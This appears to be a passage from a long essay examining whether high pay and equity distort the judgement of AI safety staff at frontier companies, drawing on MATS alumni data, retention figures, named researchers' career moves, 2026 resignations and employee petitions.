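A pledge may not make a founder care less about a high share price. If he plans to keep a fifth of his shares and give the rest to charity, a 10 percent fall in the price cuts the value of both portions by 10 percent. He could tell himself that he wants the price to rise for the charities' sake, and because he might be right, that thought is harder to resist than plain greed.

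### One applicant's promise

A pledge can also help someone discover their own motives. One person considering a job on a frontier company's safety team worried that the pay might affect their judgement. They thought they were less likely than most to be swayed, but then thought that most people who take these jobs probably believe the same. So they promised themselves and several people close to them that, if they took such a job, they would give away any pay above what they could have earned in a lower-paying one.

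They were applying for a few jobs at the time, including one at a frontier company, and almost at once found themselves much less interested in that one. They had no offer yet and didn't know what it would pay. They already lived well below their means and had thought of the promise as an unnecessary precaution. Even afterwards, they could notice the pull of the money only by imagining the job with and without it.

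This is one person's account of their own feelings, so it can't show how common the experience is. But it suggests that asking applicants whether they care about money won't work, because even honest ones may not know. The promise is a better test because it makes people at least imagine going without the money. It costs nothing to try, and nobody has to tell an employer the result.

The applicant recommended the same promise to anyone thinking of joining a frontier company to reduce extinction risk, and said people could ask them in conversation whether they were keeping it. A reader objected that some people should want more money because they would use it well. The applicant agreed that this was true of most jobs, but thought wanting more money was dangerous when it came from an organisation that might be doing harm. They compared this to a meat producer offering an animal rights campaigner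 three times her salary to push for reform from the inside.

Keeping the promise would cost far more than making it. At a company paying $400,000, someone who could have earned $100,000 elsewhere would have to give away $300,000 a year before tax, plus their shares as they vested. Doing this for several years would be better evidence of their motives than any interview. But the promise wouldn't remove every financial reason to stay. Leila could promise all her shares to malaria charities and still put off resigning for six months so that the charities would get another $1 million.

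## What is known about safety staff who join, stay, move and leave

Nobody seems to have followed a group of safety researchers through their careers and recorded their pay, work and beliefs. The closest evidence is what training programmes know about their graduates. There are also figures on how long people stay at each company, a few well-documented careers, and public statements by staff and former staff in 2026, but most of this additional evidence concerns whole companies or people who did capabilities work.

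### Where trainees go

The best-documented programme is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Applications rose roughly 20-fold over three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. In a recruitment notice, MATS reports that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active.

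The 80 percent of alumni in safety work presumably includes people on safety teams at frontier AI companies, but the figure doesn't show what the other fifth do. Estimates of how many went into capabilities work vary a good deal. In a survey of early alumni, 1.4 percent had jobs or internships in capabilities work, while 49 percent had them in alignment or in methods of controlling AI systems and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Someone at the programme, citing records that follow alumni over time, has said that eight work in safety for every one in capabilities, which would put about 10 percent in capabilities if 80 percent are in safety.

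For another estimate, a person looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 30, or 4.5 percent, were at frontier AI companies but not on an explicit safety team. The person worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of a safety job and warned that the results were only a rough guide. Some of the 30 may do policy or security work, and the count misses anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. A breakdown by company and role, which one reader requested, would be far more useful than the total.

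The gap between 1.4 and 10 percent could mean that some alumni drifted into capabilities work over the years, or only that the two sources define that work differently. On any of these figures, most people who train for safety research aren't using it as a quick way into capabilities. This is decent evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion but much weaker evidence against slow drift, because a graduate who joins an alignment team and moves to capabilities work three years later counts as a success until then.

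People who run these programmes and people who criticise them also disagree about how many graduates a programme can lose to capabilities work and still reduce risk. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so the programme might help even if half its graduates ended up in capabilities. The person who gave the eight-to-one figure thinks one new safety researcher may make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers. A critic replied that some alignment research works only on today's models and mostly makes them more useful, so the people doing it should count as capabilities researchers. If the critic is right, the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about whether the programme reduces risk.

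The jobs people get also differ from the ones they wanted. Five months after one group of fellows finished a MATS extension in 2024, 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were studying for a PhD, 17 percent had found no job and only 6 percent worked at technical safety organisations. Most of the group had aimed for a frontier AI company, but the programme found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one doing so. So a low number of graduates at the companies in those years reflected how few people the companies hired, and many of the others would have joined if they could.

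The companies have hired far more people since then, and some now train their own staff. Anthropic reports that over 35 percent of the people who completed its fellowship later joined the company to work full-time on safety. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, but its table of employers is hard to use. It lists 94 percent of one cohort's 18 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier company, so either nearly everyone was counted twice or the table contains a mistake.

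### Why people say they joined

No published survey seems to ask safety staff why they chose the work or what they turned down to do it. MATS, one of the main ways into the field, asks applicants about their motivation at the first stage. But on its empirical track in 2026, the score that decided who reached the final stage was 50 percent research skills, 35 percent technical ability and 15 percent soft skills, with no separate weight for motivation. Mentors then chose among the remaining applicants and may have considered motives. Until then, the track selected almost entirely on ability, which is roughly what supporters of higher pay recommend.

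The 2025 MATS survey asked its 123 respondents what they had gained. Thirty-two named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe needs a good résumé as much as someone trying to advance their career, so these answers don't distinguish between the two motives. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

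Slightly more is known about why leading AI researchers in general change jobs. They told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and a recruiter mentioned "some ego about changing the world". Others worry that AI systems will soon do much of their work and that their bargaining power won't last. That worry makes it harder to tell careerists from people motivated by safety, because a researcher who expects very capable AI within a few years has more reason than most both to worry about the danger and to take the highest salary she can get now.

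Access to the models matters to safety researchers too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced systems, although some employees say they get little more access than academics do. Someone who moves from a university to Anthropic for this reason will also get a very large raise, so an outsider could easily conclude, wrongly, that they moved for the money.

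### Who stays

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. In a report on tech hiring, it found that 80 percent of Anthropic's early staff were still there after two years, a higher share than at its main rivals (SignalFire, 2025). Among engineers, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic were about eight times as common as moves in the other direction, and Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind was almost 11 to one. In August, Fortune (2026) published some newer figures from Zeki, a data firm that counts how many research and advanced engineering staff a company hires for each one who leaves.

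| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80 percent means that about 11 percent of staff leave each year, and OpenAI's rate of 67 percent means that about 18 percent do. Neither firm separates safety staff from everyone else. SignalFire's data for Meta cover the whole company because Meta's AI unit had no separate LinkedIn page.

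According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80 percent refers to people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023. There can't have been many of them. If there were 200, chance alone could move the figure by five or six points either way, so Anthropic and DeepMind are effectively tied. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), retention at both Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because the companies were small and had short histories. The people Anthropic hired in those early years also joined before its shares were worth very much. Most of the present staff came later, and Amodei's reported worry is about new hires.

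Zeki's ratio of hires to departures mostly reflects how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 50 a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, although staff at both are equally likely to leave. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023. It has fallen since then, which could mean more departures, less hiring or both.

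Even perfect retention figures would not show whether people stay for the mission or for their shares. After two years, half of an ordinary four-year award has yet to vest, and Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, so a researcher devoted to the mission and one waiting for the other half would both stay. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture and the freedom it gives researchers, and thinks engineers like working on a product they use. These may well matter, but nobody has measured their effect separately from that of the money.

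Comparing the companies gives weak evidence that something besides equity helps keep staff. OpenAI's value also rose steeply in those years, but it kept fewer people, so a rising share price isn't enough to hold staff. DeepMind's staff get shares in Google's parent company, which can't multiply in value the way a start-up's can, and they stayed about as long as Anthropic's. The other factor could be the quality of the managers as easily as belief in a mission.

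A better test would be to watch Anthropic as its staff become free to sell more of their shares in 2027. If many safety researchers resign soon after the larger sale windows open and then criticise the company, that would suggest equity had kept them there. If few do, they might be content, or the company might have given them new shares.

### Moves between safety and capabilities

There seems to be no published count of people who have moved from safety teams to capabilities teams at the same company. LinkedIn data would miss most of these moves, because someone who changes teams keeps the same employer and may keep the same job title. The companies could count them easily but haven't released any figures. The evidence is a few careers that are public because the people are well known.

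Lilian Weng has probably made the clearest move towards capabilities. She led safety work at OpenAI until 2024, then co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. She left it in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better ones. But she had worked on robotics at OpenAI before she led safety work there, so her career has gone in both directions. Recursive self-improvement is also one of the things safety researchers most want to understand, and the reports don't say whether she would work on safety or capabilities.

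Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whom Elmore accused of selling out, left a charity, Open Philanthropy, to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote warmly about his seven or so years at the grant-maker, where he had time to work out what he thought about AI. His writing from those years is a long record of his beliefs before he took a company's money. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic will change his mind can compare that record with what he writes in a few years, which is impossible for most recruits.

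Other people have left companies for lower-paid safety work. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, now runs ARC. METR began as an ARC project, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. These moves show that a company salary doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but not how much money these people gave up or whether their earlier earnings made it easier to leave.

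Staff can drift toward a company's commercial interests without changing teams. Hilton told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from OpenAI's commercial side, but he thought it would probably be different now. Another former employee, speaking anonymously, said policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication, mostly checking how they would make the company look. Researchers who expected trouble wondered why they should start a project at all. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

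Managers can also move people from capabilities research into safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company recently reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, which he counts as a real sacrifice. Some of them may never have chosen safety work. If a survey of Anthropic's safety staff now found less concern about AI risk than before, the cause could be these reassignments rather than high pay.

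### Resignations in 2026

The most famous resignation of the year was that of Jacob Coxon, who had never been on a safety team. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. In a post that drew more than 100 million views, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly".

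He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that staff must stay for six before any equity vests. The size of his award isn't public, but a $2 million award vesting evenly over four years would release its first $250,000 at six months. Waiting two more months would have been easy to justify, and nobody would have noticed, so leaving when he did is good evidence that he cared more about leaving than about the shares. He also criticised OpenAI while he still held equity there, so he stood to lose money if people took his warning seriously. He could do this more safely than Kokotajlo could in 2024, because OpenAI had dropped its threat to cancel critics' vested shares.

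Coxon's case is weaker evidence about what happens inside Anthropic. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but was worried about what the pressure would do later. Four months is also too short for the slow changes that critics of the companies describe. His case does show that a person doing capabilities work can care a great deal about the danger, so staff can't simply be divided into safety people and careerists.

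Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also said that he was proud of his work, had achieved what he hoped to, and planned to study poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explains that he had wanted only to say goodbye before a quiet period and hadn't expected the letter to spread so widely. It is hard to tell from this whether the company had changed him, disappointed him or worn him out.

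In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that she had once believed she could help the company get ahead of the problems it would create, but had slowly realised that it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer. Her motives for joining seem not to have changed. By her account, the company had changed, and she had to leave to continue the work she came to do.

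*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a job can affect someone's reasoning. Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers. He later led a team that built internal research tools and systems. He was never on a safety team, but he joined largely because he believed the world would be better off if people who understood the risks were the ones building advanced AI. He published the letter on 26 November 2026, about three months after he left and a week after the company's shares began trading.

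His explanation is that if you think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead is a way of doing good. Each safety measure that might let a rival catch up then starts to look bad for the world as well as for the company. He believes this reasoning took Anthropic from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to thinking it should push ahead with AI that improves itself. He adds that the argument works only as long as the competitors look bad, which gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

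The same thing happened to him. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think that it might have made the world worse. That thought became harder to avoid as he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's concerns. He was surrounded by clever, well-meaning people with many of the same biases, and although he was already questioning the company, he didn't appreciate the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he left.

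The bias Zarkesh describes comes from altruism, so it would largely spare someone who took the job for the shares and has no need to believe that the company is saving the world. If he is right, hiring for commitment could make the problem worse, because the people who care most also find it most painful to conclude that they have been doing harm. That fits the hypothetical Leila, who kept quiet about a failed test because she had become convinced that the world was safer with Anthropic ahead. Money could still have an effect, since someone with a large shareholding has two reasons to believe the company is doing good and may notice only the altruistic one.

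Zarkesh's account is as fallible as any memory. He formed much of his present view after leaving Anthropic, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. These people could have shaped his opinions as much as his Anthropic colleagues had before. Coxon, a former employee who had a different job, supports him on one point. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. However, Coxon's interview came out first, and Zarkesh may have read it.

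### Staff who speak up without leaving

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several other colleagues also endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hubinger replied about ten weeks before the company's listing, when bad publicity could have cost everyone who worked there money. If equity silences people, those who still have the most to lose should be the quietest, and Hubinger is a clear exception.

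Employees who say such things may be taking less of a risk than it appears, because industry leaders are saying them too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called the race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's reply went further by admitting a gap in his own company's preparations, but it concerned a general problem that Anthropic openly discusses. Revealing a specific failed test the week before a release would be much harder.

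In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US military. According to a passage that Reece (2026) copied to his blog, the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and the letter would let staff at each company know where the others stood. The OpenAI signers were helping a direct competitor, which would be surprising if they cared mainly about the value of OpenAI's shares.

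A larger petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. The phrase means slowing capabilities work so that safety work has time to catch up. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed it, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Several of the companies have themselves publicly called for pacing the frontier, as Zarkesh notes, so signing hardly meant defying an employer. A general slowdown also needn't hurt the value of the signers' shares much, because a company whose competitors slow down too keeps its competitive position.

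The number of signers is also hard to interpret. Even if every signer worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would be only about one in nine of the two companies' staff, and including Google's employees makes the share smaller. The rest may have disagreed, been too busy, never seen the petition or worried about their jobs. Nobody has published the signers' teams, so the share of safety staff who signed is unknown.

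Some of the pressure has worked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its spokesperson attributed the change to how quickly its technology is advancing. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

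Curi attributes this influence to the extreme scarcity of the best researchers. Scarcity also explains their high pay, so high pay and outspokenness may go together among the most sought-after people. They can find another job within days, and some have vesting schedules that leave them less to lose. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep such people. The view that equity silences staff should therefore apply much less to a famous scientist than to an engineer two years out of university, whom the company could replace and whose unvested shares may be worth more than everything else she owns.

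We can learn little about that engineer from Curi's report, which relies heavily on unnamed sources and describes a small elite, many of whom do capabilities work. The engineer would also have seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers that same week.

Coxon, Hubinger and the people who signed the letters show that some people with shares will criticise an AI company, but not how many others keep quiet. Suppose 500 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had serious doubts about the company, and equity silenced 95 percent of them. Twenty-five would still speak out. If only 30 had serious doubts and equity silenced nobody, outsiders would see almost the same number of critics. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to ask a random sample of staff, anonymously, what they believe and whether they have said so at work.
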